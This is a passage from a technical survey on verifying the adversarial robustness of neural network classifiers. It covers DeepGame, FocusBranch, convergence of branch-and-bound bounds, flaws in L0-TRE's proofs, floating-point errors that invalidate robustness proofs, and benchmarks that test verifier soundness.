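They also ran a single round on one photograph with each of five ImageNet networks. For AlexNet, this settled the radius at 2. They call VGG-16 the most robust, with an estimate of 15, but no lower bound can exceed 1 after one round, so the ranking of the other four networks depends entirely on how well the program searched for adversarial examples. A second round on a 224 × 224-pixel photograph would need about 20 billion evaluations.

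### Choosing features in a two-player game

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) divides an image into features, which are non-overlapping groups of pixels. Its program, DeepGame, can form the groups by how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer, or with a standard image-processing method that doesn't use the network. It then treats the search for adversarial examples as a game. The first player picks a feature, the second raises or lowers one element in it by a fixed step τ, and they take turns until the image is misclassified or too far from the original.

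The second player always tries to minimize the distance to an adversarial example. If the first player does too, perfect play gives the robustness radius, up to the coarseness of the grid. If the first player tries to maximize the distance, perfect play gives what Wu and colleagues call feature robustness.

Feature robustness is easier to follow in a simpler version, where the first player picks one feature and keeps it. In Wu and colleagues' example, an attacker who can change any part of a picture needs to change two pixels. An attacker limited to one feature needs to change three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat or five in the grass. The feature robustness is five, the largest of these numbers. With a budget of four pixels, an attacker restricted to the grass can't succeed, but with seven, every feature is vulnerable.

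For simplicity, the example counts changed pixels, which is the ℓ0 distance. DeepGame's guarantees cover distances such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but Wu and colleagues state that the guarantees don't extend to ℓ0. The guarantees also require a known Lipschitz constant for the network's confidence values. If the margin at a grid point is large enough relative to this constant and the grid spacing, the whole cell around that point is safe. This condition must hold at every grid point, so points near the decision boundary, where the margin is small, can make a very fine grid necessary.

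If the condition holds, the true radius is at most the grid's answer and at least that answer minus half the width of a grid cell. The width is τ for ℓ∞, and τ times the square root of the number of elements for ℓ2. For a digit image with 784 elements, the ℓ2 width is 28τ, so the true radius is at most 14τ below the grid's answer.

### Searching the game tree from both sides

Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images, which is far too many to explore completely. DeepGame therefore uses different searches for the two bounds.

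The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to compute the upper bound. It follows promising moves to the edge of the explored tree, adds the next possible moves, and plays random moves from each one until the game ends. It then passes the results back up the tree to guide later choices. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far.

For the lower bound on the radius it uses A*, a search that always continues from the position with the smallest estimated total distance. The estimate is the distance already covered plus the margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, much like the one GeoCert uses to order facets. It never exceeds the true distance to an adversarial example, so the search can't skip past a nearer one. (A* search with an estimate of this kind is called admissible.)

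DeepGame raises the lower bound each time it finishes examining all sequences of moves up to a given length. Wu and colleagues assume that all sequences of the same length end at the same distance. That is true for ℓ1 if no move undoes another, but not for ℓ2. Under ℓ2, two moves on one element reach a distance of 2τ, while one move on each of two elements reaches only about 1.41τ, so a valid bound has to use the smaller distance.

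When the first player wants the longest distance, DeepGame computes the lower bound with alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs. Suppose the program has shown that any adversarial example in one feature is at a distance of at least 0.5. If it then finds one at 0.3 in another feature, it can skip the rest of that feature, because the first player would never pick it. The best value among the features examined so far is a lower bound on the feature robustness, because examining more features can only raise the maximum.

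### DeepGame's intervals

On an image of a handwritten 4, DeepGame's ℓ2 interval was 0.012 to 2.84, so the upper bound was more than 230 times the lower one. The grid correction subtracts 14τ from the lower bound, so τ would have to be below about 0.0009 for any of the 0.012 to remain. Each round of the Monte Carlo search typically took minutes, while rounds of A* took minutes at first and hours once the tree had grown.

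Wu and colleagues then limited the changes to between two and ten of the image's features and gave every case the same budget of 10 Monte Carlo rounds and 1,000 A* rounds. The gap between the lower and upper bounds widened as they allowed changes to more features. This is a practical reason to divide an image into features, because analysing a small group of pixels can give a useful answer in a time too short to settle the question for the whole image.

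The feature-robustness intervals were narrower. For a CIFAR-10 image of a ship with ten features, the upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 to 1.75 in three rounds, while the lower bound reached 0.48. For a speed-limit sign, changing a single pixel in any one of five features was enough to change the classification. But at least one other feature could be changed in any way within the allowed distance without changing the classification, so there was no upper bound to report.

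DeepGame can also work purely as an attack. Enlarging the A* estimate makes the search favour positions likely to be near an adversarial example, but it gives up the lower bound. Wu and colleagues compared this version with other attacks, including L0-TRE after one round, on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows the mean number of changed pixels and the mean time in seconds.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
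|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 in 4.06 | 2.86 in 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 in 17.06 | 3.52 in 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 in 0.17 | 2.62 in 0.25 |

By these figures, L0-TRE's adversarial examples on digits changed over 50% more pixels than Carlini–Wagner's, although Ruan and colleagues describe its results there as comparable to those of the other two attacks. L0-TRE was by far the fastest of the three, and on CIFAR-10 it found the adversarial examples with the fewest changed pixels.

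An upper bound alone can show that a network is fragile. Wu and colleagues tested the winning network from a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. On average, changing 4.85 of the 37,632 input elements altered its answer. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. A colour pixel has three elements, and some papers count pixels while others count elements, so the same image can have two different ℓ0 radii.

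### The same game on video

In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) applied the method to a network that recognises human activities. They measured ℓ2 distance on the optical flow, which records how each pixel appears to move from one frame to the next. The first player chooses a pair of neighbouring frames, and the second changes the flow between them. For the upper bound, they used a gradient search instead of Monte Carlo tree search.

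For a video of a hammer throw, the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000 rounds of A* and the upper bound was 5670.31 after 20 rounds of gradient search. The upper bound was about 107 times the lower bound, so the interval has limited use. The gradient took about 30 minutes per frame to compute, and later updates of the lower bound could take hours. As with images, the lower bound rose faster when fewer flows could change.

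Wu and Kwiatkowska also considered changes that brighten a whole frame evenly. After only ten rounds, the lower bound was 548.68, measured on the video itself rather than its flow. This is much larger than 52.95, but small changes across a whole frame add up to a large distance. Adding 1 to every colour value in two frames of 224 × 224 pixels already gives an ℓ2 distance of 548.69. If the values run from 0 to 255, the bound covers only an increase in brightness too small to see.

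### Proving many sets of pixels safe at once

Recent verifiers for ℓ0 fix a number of pixels, ε, and try to prove that no change to ε or fewer pixels can alter the class. They use relaxations that hold for every possible pixel value, so they don't need L0-TRE's grid. They also don't have to check every set of pixels separately. If a verifier proves that a block of 20 pixels can take any values without altering the class, the proof also covers all 1,140 sets of three pixels inside the block.

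Every set of ε pixels must lie within at least one block. A collection of blocks with this property is called a covering design. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, so three proofs are enough. Covering all 80 million triples of pixels in a digit image with blocks of 20 takes at least 70,000 blocks. Larger blocks would reduce that number, but each would be harder to prove safe.

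*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier verifiers built on this idea. Calzone, from 2023, tries to prove each block safe with a fast incomplete method and covers a failed block with smaller ones. If a block of exactly ε pixels still fails, a mixed-integer solver decides it. Calzone chooses the block sizes in advance by measuring how often proofs succeed on a sample of blocks and how long they take. CoVerD, from 2024, allows blocks of different sizes in the same design.

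The third verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, uses the fact that at most ε pixels in a block can change at once. Backward bound propagation produces a linear expression, which the verifier minimises over an ℓ0 ball by calculating how much each pixel could lower it and subtracting the ε largest amounts. This bound is quick to compute over the whole image but usually too loose for larger ε. It is tighter over a block because the verifier has fewer pixels to choose from.

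### FocusBranch

Deng and colleagues' own verifier, FocusBranch, extends these methods with parts that are more flexible than blocks. Each part has a set S of pixels and a level l, and it allows at most ε − l changed pixels outside S. Suppose an image has eight pixels, ε is 4, S is {1, 3, 7, 8} and l is 2, so at most two changes can fall outside S. Let the linear expression be 1.4 at the original image, and let the pixels be able to lower it by these amounts:

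| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Over the whole ball, the four largest reductions come from pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6. They add up to 1.5, which gives a bound of −0.1, too low to prove safety. All four pixels are outside S, so this part doesn't allow all four to change together. Its worst case is changing pixels 1 and 7 from S and the two remaining pixels with the largest reductions, 2 and 4. These reductions add up to 1.3, so the bound is 0.1 and the part is safe.

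One way to split the problem is to start from the whole ball, with S empty and l = 0. The program creates one part for each pixel, putting that pixel in S and raising l to 1. It splits any part it can't prove safe by adding a second pixel, then a third. Once it proves a part safe, it can drop every larger set formed by adding pixels to S. If it proves the parts for all but 20 of 784 pixels, it has only the 190 pairs among those 20 left to check, instead of all 306,936 pairs.

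The other way uses covering designs, as in the earlier verifiers. FocusBranch tests sample parts at several levels and starts with the plan it estimates to be fastest. It sends undecided parts with exactly ε chosen pixels to a mixed-integer solver. On one network at five pixels, the full method solved 61 of 70 problems, compared with 49 when it only added pixels and 56 when it used only covering designs.

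The experiments covered 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons, for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. Deng and colleagues first removed every image with a known adversarial example within the target number of pixels. They allowed 1,800 seconds per problem, or 3,600 for the largest network, on a server with four H100 GPUs. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of the 3,189 remaining cases.

| Pixels | Cases | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by CoVerD+top-t-GP |
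|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

The overall rate of 87.8% depends on how many cases there are at each number of pixels, so the rates for each number of pixels are more useful. At three pixels, the two verifiers proved almost the same number of cases, but FocusBranch was usually much faster. Its mean time for a proof was under 17 seconds on eleven of the networks. L0-TRE would need billions of evaluations at three pixels and would still check only grid values.

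FocusBranch's improvement comes partly from its new way of splitting and partly from bounding many parts at once on the GPU, which CoVerD+top-t-GP can't do. Deng and colleagues credit this batching for the gains on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch rarely uses its new splits. The results varied a lot between networks. At six pixels, FocusBranch proved 88.7% of the cases on one digit network and 8.5% on a network for clothing images.

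Some of the 390 cases without a proof may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, in which case more time would not have produced a proof of robustness. FocusBranch is slow to find such examples because it works through the parts level by level, and Deng and colleagues recommend running an attack first.

### What is left when the time runs out

A FocusBranch run that reaches its time limit returns neither a proof nor an adversarial example, so it doesn't narrow the interval for the radius, even if only one part of the run is unsettled. The earlier covering-design verifiers have the same limitation, since one unproved block can contain an adversarial example.

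Some unfinished FocusBranch runs contain a usable lower bound. A part at level l allows at most ε − l changes outside S, so it includes every change to ε − l or fewer pixels anywhere in the image. If a run at six pixels has proved one part at level 1 safe, then every change to five or fewer pixels is safe. The program doesn't report this bound, but the omission matters little because bounding the whole ball at five pixels would usually have given the same result immediately. Parts at level ε, where the covering-design method can start, give no such bound.

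L0-TRE also can't use results from an unfinished round, because it has to try all the sets before it can rank them. If it is stopped during its third round, it returns the bounds from the second. DeepGame's upper bound can improve after any simulated game, so an interruption wastes less of its search.

As with other verifiers, running one of these verifiers at several distances and adding an attack gives an interval for the radius. In Deng and colleagues' results for a digit network with 384 neurons, 38 of the 99 correctly classified images had known adversarial examples with at most six changed pixels, and FocusBranch proved that another 49 had none. For the other 12, it remained unknown whether the radius was more than six pixels.

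## Checking whether the bounds must reach the true value

The bounds from an anytime algorithm can be valid at every step and still never meet. A convergence argument shows that they must meet, but these arguments vary in strength. Convergence in the limit means that the gap between them eventually falls below any positive number. Termination means that the gap reaches zero, or a chosen tolerance, after finitely many steps. A rate limits how large the gap can be after a given number of steps.

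A proof that a program terminates doesn't show how large the gap between its bounds will be if it is stopped early. Only a convergence rate does. For example, one program's gap could stay at 1 for a billion steps and then drop to 0, while another's closes in ten steps, and both programs would terminate. The bounds may also converge to something other than the true value, because the optimisers for multipliers and slopes converge at best to the minimum of a relaxation, which may be below the true minimum.

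### Splitting every unstable neuron

If k neurons are unstable in the ball, they have at most 2ᵏ combinations of states, and a linear program finds the exact smallest margin for each. A search that splits neurons therefore terminates with M(ε) after at most 2ᵏ − 1 splits. Xu and colleagues prove that their verifier is complete by considering the worst case, where it splits every unstable neuron.

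Their proof also has to deal with combinations that no input produces. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The true minimum is 0.3. No input makes the first neuron inactive and the second active, because x can't be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. A verifier that ignores these conditions would still compute a bound for this combination, using the margin 1.3 − 2x, which is −0.7 at x = 1. It would have no neurons left to split, so it would never prove robustness. Solving a linear program that includes the conditions shows that no input satisfies them, so the verifier can discard this combination.

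β-CROWN's multipliers can do the same. The method adds β1·x for the condition x ≤ 0 and subtracts β2·(x − 0.5) for the condition x ≥ 0.5. If β1 = 2 + β2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.3 + 0.5·β2, which rises without limit as β2 grows. But the main theorem of *Beta-CROWN* (2021) concerns the best possible multipliers, and an optimiser that stops after a fixed number of steps may not get close to them. A verifier that relies on such an optimiser at the end of a branch, without a linear program as a fallback, may never settle that branch.

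The argument also depends on the neurons being piecewise linear. After a split, a ReLU is linear on each side, so it has no relaxation error left. A sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function some networks use instead, is still curved on both sides of any split, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear.

If all 300 neurons of a collision-avoidance network were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Branch and Bound Methods* (Boyd, Ghosh and Magnani, 2003) puts the practical limit for checking every combination at about 30 yes-or-no variables, which already give about a billion combinations. In the worst case, branch and bound computes almost twice as many bounds as there are combinations, because it also bounds the parts it later splits. But in an illustration with four variables, it solves only 7 problems, while checking every combination would take 16.

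The 2ᵏ limit guarantees that the search ends, but not how fast the bounds improve before then. In the example network, the lower bound didn't move until the second and last split. In a larger network, it could stay unchanged for millions of splits without contradicting the theorem. Bisection narrows the bounds at a known rate per query, but a single query can take up to 2ᵏ − 1 splits.

### Shrinking the boxes

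Input splitting needs a different argument, because a program can go on halving a box forever. Boyd and colleagues prove that the search still reaches any chosen tolerance if its bounds meet two conditions:

- On every box, the lower bound is at or below the true minimum and the upper bound is at or above it.
- The difference between the two bounds goes to zero as the longest side of the box does. For any tolerance, there must be one side length that is short enough everywhere in the ball.

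The program must also choose the box with the lowest lower bound each time and cut it across its longest side. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Once there are k boxes, at least one of them has no more than 1/k of the original volume.
2. If the original box was a cube, cutting the longest side keeps every box's longest side within twice its shortest. A box with a small volume therefore has short sides.
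3. The box that the program cut to make this one was also small, so its own two bounds were close together.
4. The program chose that box because its lower bound was the lowest, so this was the global lower bound L at the time. The global upper bound U was no higher than the box's upper bound, so L and U were close together too.

Without the rule about the longest side, the lower bound L may never improve. In the example network at ε = 0.4, interval propagation starts with L = −0.6. If the program cuts only x1, interval propagation on the boxes along the right-hand edge still uses x2 = 0.4 for one neuron and x2 = −0.4 for the other. L therefore stays at −0.6 forever, although both conditions on the bounds hold.

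*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) applies this theorem to neural networks using a Lipschitz constant K for the margin. It runs the network once at the centre of each box and uses the margin there as the upper bound. Subtracting K times half the box's diagonal gives the lower bound. The bounds differ by at most a tolerance η once the diagonal is no longer than 2η/K, so both conditions hold.

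The same method works in the example network with ℓ∞ distance. Each neuron's output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so K = 4 is a valid constant for the margin, although the smallest is 2. Dividing the ball at ε = 0.4 into equal squares gives the following bounds. The last column shows how many boxes the same number of halvings would make for a 784-pixel digit image.

| Squares | L | U | Boxes with 784 inputs |
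|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | about 10²³⁶ |
| 16 | 0 | 0.4 | about 10⁴⁷² |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.3 | about 10⁷⁰⁸ |

The gap halves each time the program halves every side, so this argument gives a rate of convergence. With two inputs, the rate is useful, and 64 squares are enough to prove robustness. A program that only needs the sign of the margin can prove it with 29 evaluations, including those of the larger squares, if it splits only squares whose lower bound is zero or less. With 784 inputs, halving every side even once is infeasible because it produces 2^784 boxes.

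Choosing boxes by their lower bounds usually avoids producing most of the grid, but Boyd and colleagues stress that in the worst case the program produces all of it. In their five-variable example from control theory, the program discarded nothing for about the first 100 iterations. After about 1,000 iterations, it had discarded 82% of the volume and the gap between the bounds was 0.0155. Reducing the gap to 0.001 took about another 1,000 iterations.

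### Why some problems converge faster than the worst case

For a full grid with two inputs, a tolerance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many boxes. Entesari and colleagues needed far fewer on a controller with two inputs. Over 20 optimisation problems, the total number of branches was about 1,100 for a tolerance of 0.1, 4,300 for 0.01 and 8,800 for 0.001.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, explain why the cost varies so much. They study programs that know a Lipschitz constant and can otherwise only evaluate the function at points of their choice. In terms of the margin, the number of evaluations needed to find the minimum and certify it to within η is nearly proportional to the integral of

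1/(m(x) − M(ε) + η)ᵈ

over the ball, where d is the number of inputs. Areas where the margin is well above its minimum add little to this integral, because a few widely spaced evaluations are enough to rule them out. Areas where it is close to the minimum add a lot.

The number of evaluations therefore depends on how much of the ball is nearly as bad as the worst input. If the margin rises steeply in every direction from a single worst input, each tenfold reduction in η adds roughly the same number of evaluations. If the margin is the same everywhere, the program needs about (K/η)ᵈ evaluations, as many as a full grid. The controller's results are closer to the first case. In the example network, the margin is at its minimum along the whole right-hand edge of the square, and the integral grows about tenfold with each tenfold reduction in η.

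This last case shows that certifying a minimum can take much more work than finding it. On a constant function, the first evaluation finds the minimum, but the program must search the entire ball to rule out a narrow dip between the points it has tried. The upper bound can therefore be exact from the start, while the lower bound takes exponential work to reach it.

Nobody can use the formula to predict the running time for a new image, because it requires knowing the margin at every input in the ball. The lower limit on the number of evaluations doesn't apply to verifiers that use the network's weights. For example, if the margin is linear over the whole ball, such a verifier can find the exact minimum with one linear program, however many input variables the network has.

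The order of convergence also matters. The bounds in the table are first-order, so halving the sides of a box halves the gap, whereas a second-order method would quarter it. *Convergence-order analysis of branch-and-bound algorithms for constrained problems* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) studies convergence order for general optimisation problems. The triangle relaxation is first-order at the bend of a ReLU. For a neuron whose input ranges from −w to w, the relaxation's upper line is w/2 too high at zero, so halving the range halves the error.

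### A grid with a known Lipschitz constant

A program can also choose all its points in advance, as a grid. If every input in the ball is within a distance h of some grid point, the true smallest margin is at most K·h below the smallest margin on the grid. When the smallest margin on the grid is greater than K·h, the whole ball is safe.

Without a valid K, checking the grid points does not prove that the region is safe. Suppose the network's margin depends on a single pixel, 0.5 and 0.75 are neighbouring grid values, and the margin is 0.3 at both. The margin could fall in a straight line to −0.1 at 0.625 and rise again, and the grid would miss the adversarial example. This dip has a slope of 3.2, so a valid K must be at least 3.2. With h = 0.125, K·h is then at least 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so a program that uses a valid K would not declare the pixel safe. K has to hold for every pair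 of inputs in the region, so the steepest slope in a sample of inputs may be too low.

Wu and colleagues' condition for DeepGame is too strict to be of much use, because every grid point in the ball has to meet it. If the decision boundary passes through the ball, some grid points are too close to it to meet the condition, however fine the grid, unless the boundary runs exactly between the cells. In the example network, any grid that includes (0.5, 0) fails because the margin there is 0.

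Certifying cells separately can fix this. A large enough margin at a grid point is a proof that the cell around it is safe, and the lower bound on the radius is the distance to the nearest cell without such a proof. In the example network with K = 4, the lower bound is 0.35 at a spacing of 0.1, 0.425 at 0.05, and 0.485 at 0.01. The error is 1.5 times the spacing, so the bound converges to the true radius of 0.5 as the spacing shrinks. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as Wu and colleagues show for their own grid.

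### The lower-bound proof for L0-TRE

L0-TRE tries every set of t pixels in round t. Ruan and colleagues claim that both of its bounds reach the true radius in finite time. Their 2019 conference version repeats the claim and uses the same test for the lower bound, but refers readers to the appendix of the 2018 version for the proofs. Later versions of a paper don't always correct earlier proofs. Sälzer and Lange note that an extended version of Katz and colleagues' paper still contained a flaw from the original NP-completeness argument.

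L0-TRE raises the lower bound to t if the network still assigns the original class to the top-ranked trial input, the one that most reduces confidence in that class. To prove that this is valid, Ruan and colleagues suppose that some adversarial example changes at most t pixels. The top-ranked input reduces confidence at least as much as that example does, and they conclude from this that the network must misclassify the top-ranked input too.

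With two classes, this is correct. The confidences add up to 1, so the class changes when confidence in the original class falls below a half, and a larger fall can't undo the change. With three classes, it can fail, because the lost confidence may be split between the other two classes. The following numbers are made up, but they satisfy all the theorem's assumptions.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Fall in class 1 | Margin |
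|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.70 |
| change A | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| change B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Change A ranks first and the input stays in class 1, so L0-TRE labels every change to t pixels safe, even though change B is adversarial. The networks in Ruan and colleagues' experiments distinguish at least ten classes, so the proof does not cover them, though the reported lower bounds may still be correct.

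The repair takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already run every trial input through the network. It can check the class of each one instead of only the top-ranked one. Ranking by margin also works if the program uses the margin both to choose the worst values for each set of pixels and to compare the sets. Checking only the input that L0-TRE currently keeps for each set is not enough, because A and B could be different values of the same pixels.

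### The grid in L0-TRE

The repaired test covers only the grid values. Ruan and colleagues use a spacing of 0.25 and assume the network has a Lipschitz constant, but they don't compute one. Their error formula also fails if applied literally to the ℓ0 distance. Moving every pixel by half a grid step changes all n pixels, however small the step, so a finer grid never reduces the error. The formula makes sense if ℓ0 limits which pixels can change and ℓ∞ measures how far their values are from the grid.

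With four values per pixel, every brightness from 0 to 1 is within 0.125 of a grid value only if the values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The proof then requires the smallest margin among the trial inputs to be greater than K/8. Since confidences lie between 0 and 1, the margin can't be more than 1, so no image could pass if K were 8 or more. If the smallest margin is positive but not greater than K/8, the round is inconclusive and the program has to try a finer grid.

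### The upper bounds and the claim of convergence

The proof that L0-TRE's upper bounds never rise has a gap. Ruan and colleagues argue that if one change reduces the confidence more than another, it must involve no more pixels, but this doesn't follow. Keeping the lowest upper bound found so far ensures that the reported bound never rises, without any proof about the ranking.

Their argument that the gap closes is also wrong as written. In it, the lower bound rises to n, the total number of pixels, as t rises to n. On an image with 784 pixels and a radius of 3, a lower bound of 784 would be false. A simpler argument works with the repaired test. If the nearest adversarial example on the grid changes r pixels, the program finds one in round r, after finitely many evaluations, and stops with the exact radius for the grid values.

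In the worst case, the search must run all n rounds. With four values per pixel, this takes about 5ⁿ evaluations, or about 10⁵⁴⁸ for 784 pixels. Ruan and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness establishes only this running time.

The repaired algorithm's lower bound rises at a known rate. If round t ends without an adversarial example, the lower bound for grid values is t, and how much work each round takes is known in advance. The upper bound has no such rate and can stay far above the radius until the round that finds the nearest adversarial example.

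## Checking that a reported bound is valid

The guarantees so far assume exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs. In practice, networks and verifiers round most of the numbers they compute, and verifiers are complicated programs that contain bugs. A verifier based on a correct algorithm can therefore report a lower bound above the true radius, or an adversarial example that the network in use classifies correctly.

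### How rounding changes the sign of a margin

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each operation. Single precision keeps about seven digits and double precision about sixteen. The effect is easier to follow on an imaginary computer that keeps three. Suppose the margin at some input is the sum

2.5 + 0.004 − 2.5 − 0.001 = 0.003.

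The exact margin is positive, so the input keeps its class. Working from left to right, the computer gets 2.504 and rounds it to 2.50. Subtracting 2.5 leaves 0, and the final result is −0.001, which would mean a misclassification. If the computer cancels the two 2.5s first, it gets 0.003. Only the order of the additions differs between the two calculations.

With all four signs reversed, the exact margin is −0.003, but computing it from left to right gives 0.001, so a verifier that rounds this way can miss an adversarial example.

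In the standard model of rounding, which *TAO* (2025) also uses, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. The error is small compared with the numbers in the sum, but it may not be small compared with the margin, which can be much smaller than those numbers.

Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs add their own tolerances. They commonly accept a value of 0.00001 for the switch a as 0. In the constraint y ≤ u·a with u = 1000, this lets a supposedly inactive neuron output up to 0.01, so the solver may return an "adversarial example" that the network classifies correctly. A best bound of 10⁻⁷ on the margin also does not prove that the margin is positive if the solver is accurate only to 10⁻⁶.

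Bisection makes these problems more likely because it moves towards distances where the smallest margin is close to zero. In the example network, the smallest margin at a distance of 0.4999999 is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### The verified network and the deployed one

A verifier analyses a description of the network, while the deployed network is a program running on particular hardware. The program may use a shorter number format or add terms in a different order, and its library may compute convolutions with a faster algorithm that has larger rounding errors.

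Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness proof. They used the complete mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues on two small networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then found the input with the lowest margin in the ball around it. They made tiny random changes to that input, looking for one that the deployed network misclassified. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the convolutions and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast convolution method, accounted for 32 of the 82, and matrix multiplication on a GPU for 8.

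These rates are weak evidence about ordinary proofs, because Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline images. But bisecting on the distance also leads to borderline cases, so its last proof is the most exposed to this problem.

It was harder to get a false proof from CROWN, a looser verifier. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the dimmed ones, because its relaxation error was larger than the remaining margin. Looseness doesn't reliably prevent errors, however, and Jia and Rinard also built a network with specially chosen weights on which CROWN was wrong.

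The error can also be large. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network where one neuron adds 1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number. If rounding loses the 1, one of the two classes disappears from the verifier's calculation. They ran the verifier with three different solvers, and each time it wrongly reported that the network was safe at every setting tested. Slightly changing the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

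Even if the verifier's arithmetic is exact, a correct proof about the full-precision network may not apply to the program in use. Someone who controls the weights can build a network that behaves normally in full precision and changes its predicted class only in one deployment environment.

One could instead verify the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried this with general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems, allowing 900 seconds for each. Most runs were inconclusive, and about 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

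### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

A false proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the adversarial examples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find. This left 206 hidden examples in 26 small networks, and any proof of robustness for the balls that contain them must be wrong.

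Three well-known verifiers have produced proofs of false statements. When they split neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false statements on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces blocks of values with their averages. Both verifiers relied on the same library, which assumed that the blocks never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed the error. A 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false statements on three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

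A verifier can also pass this test by failing to reach an answer. PyRAT made no false claims on the networks it supported, but it found none of the hidden examples either, so the result shows only that these problems did not expose a bug.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite error, using problems that are robust by construction. Tests of five verifiers raised several concerns about numerical tolerances and found one programming bug.

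Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the same runs from the field's annual competition in two ways after finding counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. They counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 55 of the 62 and 437 of the 495.

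The error count rises because a tolerance admits more counterexamples, and each one contradicts every proof for the same problem. Some of the extra "errors" may be correct proofs, since a property that holds exactly can fail under a tolerance. For this reason, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, changed the rule so that the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

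Under the new rule, the 2026 regular track recorded 1,135 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 955 of them from Agate, a tool in early development. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one, while five of the thirteen tools had none. The true number of false proofs may be higher, because on most problems the organisers learn of a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One exception is a set of 100 networks built from logic formulas, for which the correct answers are known in advance.

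### Checking an upper bound

The basic check of an upper bound is to run the network on the adversarial example and measure its distance from the original input. Rounding can affect the result, so the checker should save the example in the format that the deployed network receives, reload it, and do the whole check on this copy with the deployed network. The checker should also allow no tolerance on the valid input range and round the distance up.

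The check needs to use the saved copy of the adversarial example because saving can change it. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so rounding can move each pixel by up to about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may undo the misclassification or change the distance from the original image.

Examples with a margin very close to zero are unreliable even when the input is stored exactly. The example network has an exact margin of 0 at (0.5, 2⁻²⁵), which counts as a misclassification. In single precision, a program that subtracts the two neurons' outputs from 1 one at a time gets a margin of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the input keeps its original class. A program that adds the outputs first and then subtracts the sum from 1 gets 0, which is a misclassification.

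Accepting a slightly looser upper bound avoids the rounding problem. At (0.501, 0) the margin is −0.002, which is much larger in size than any rounding error in this network, and the upper bound rises only from 0.5 to 0.501. If the network will run on several kinds of hardware, the example is worth replaying on each. The check takes only a few runs of the network.

### Rounding outwards and leaving an allowance

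A lower bound is a statement about every input in the ball, so no single run can confirm it. Outward rounding deals with the verifier's own arithmetic by rounding the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. On the three-digit computer, the sum from the start of the section becomes

[2.50, 2.51] → [0, 0.01] → [−0.001, 0.009].

The final range contains both the exact margin, 0.003, and the rounded one, −0.001. Because its lower end is negative, the verifier doesn't report the network as robust, which is correct for a network that may run on such a computer.

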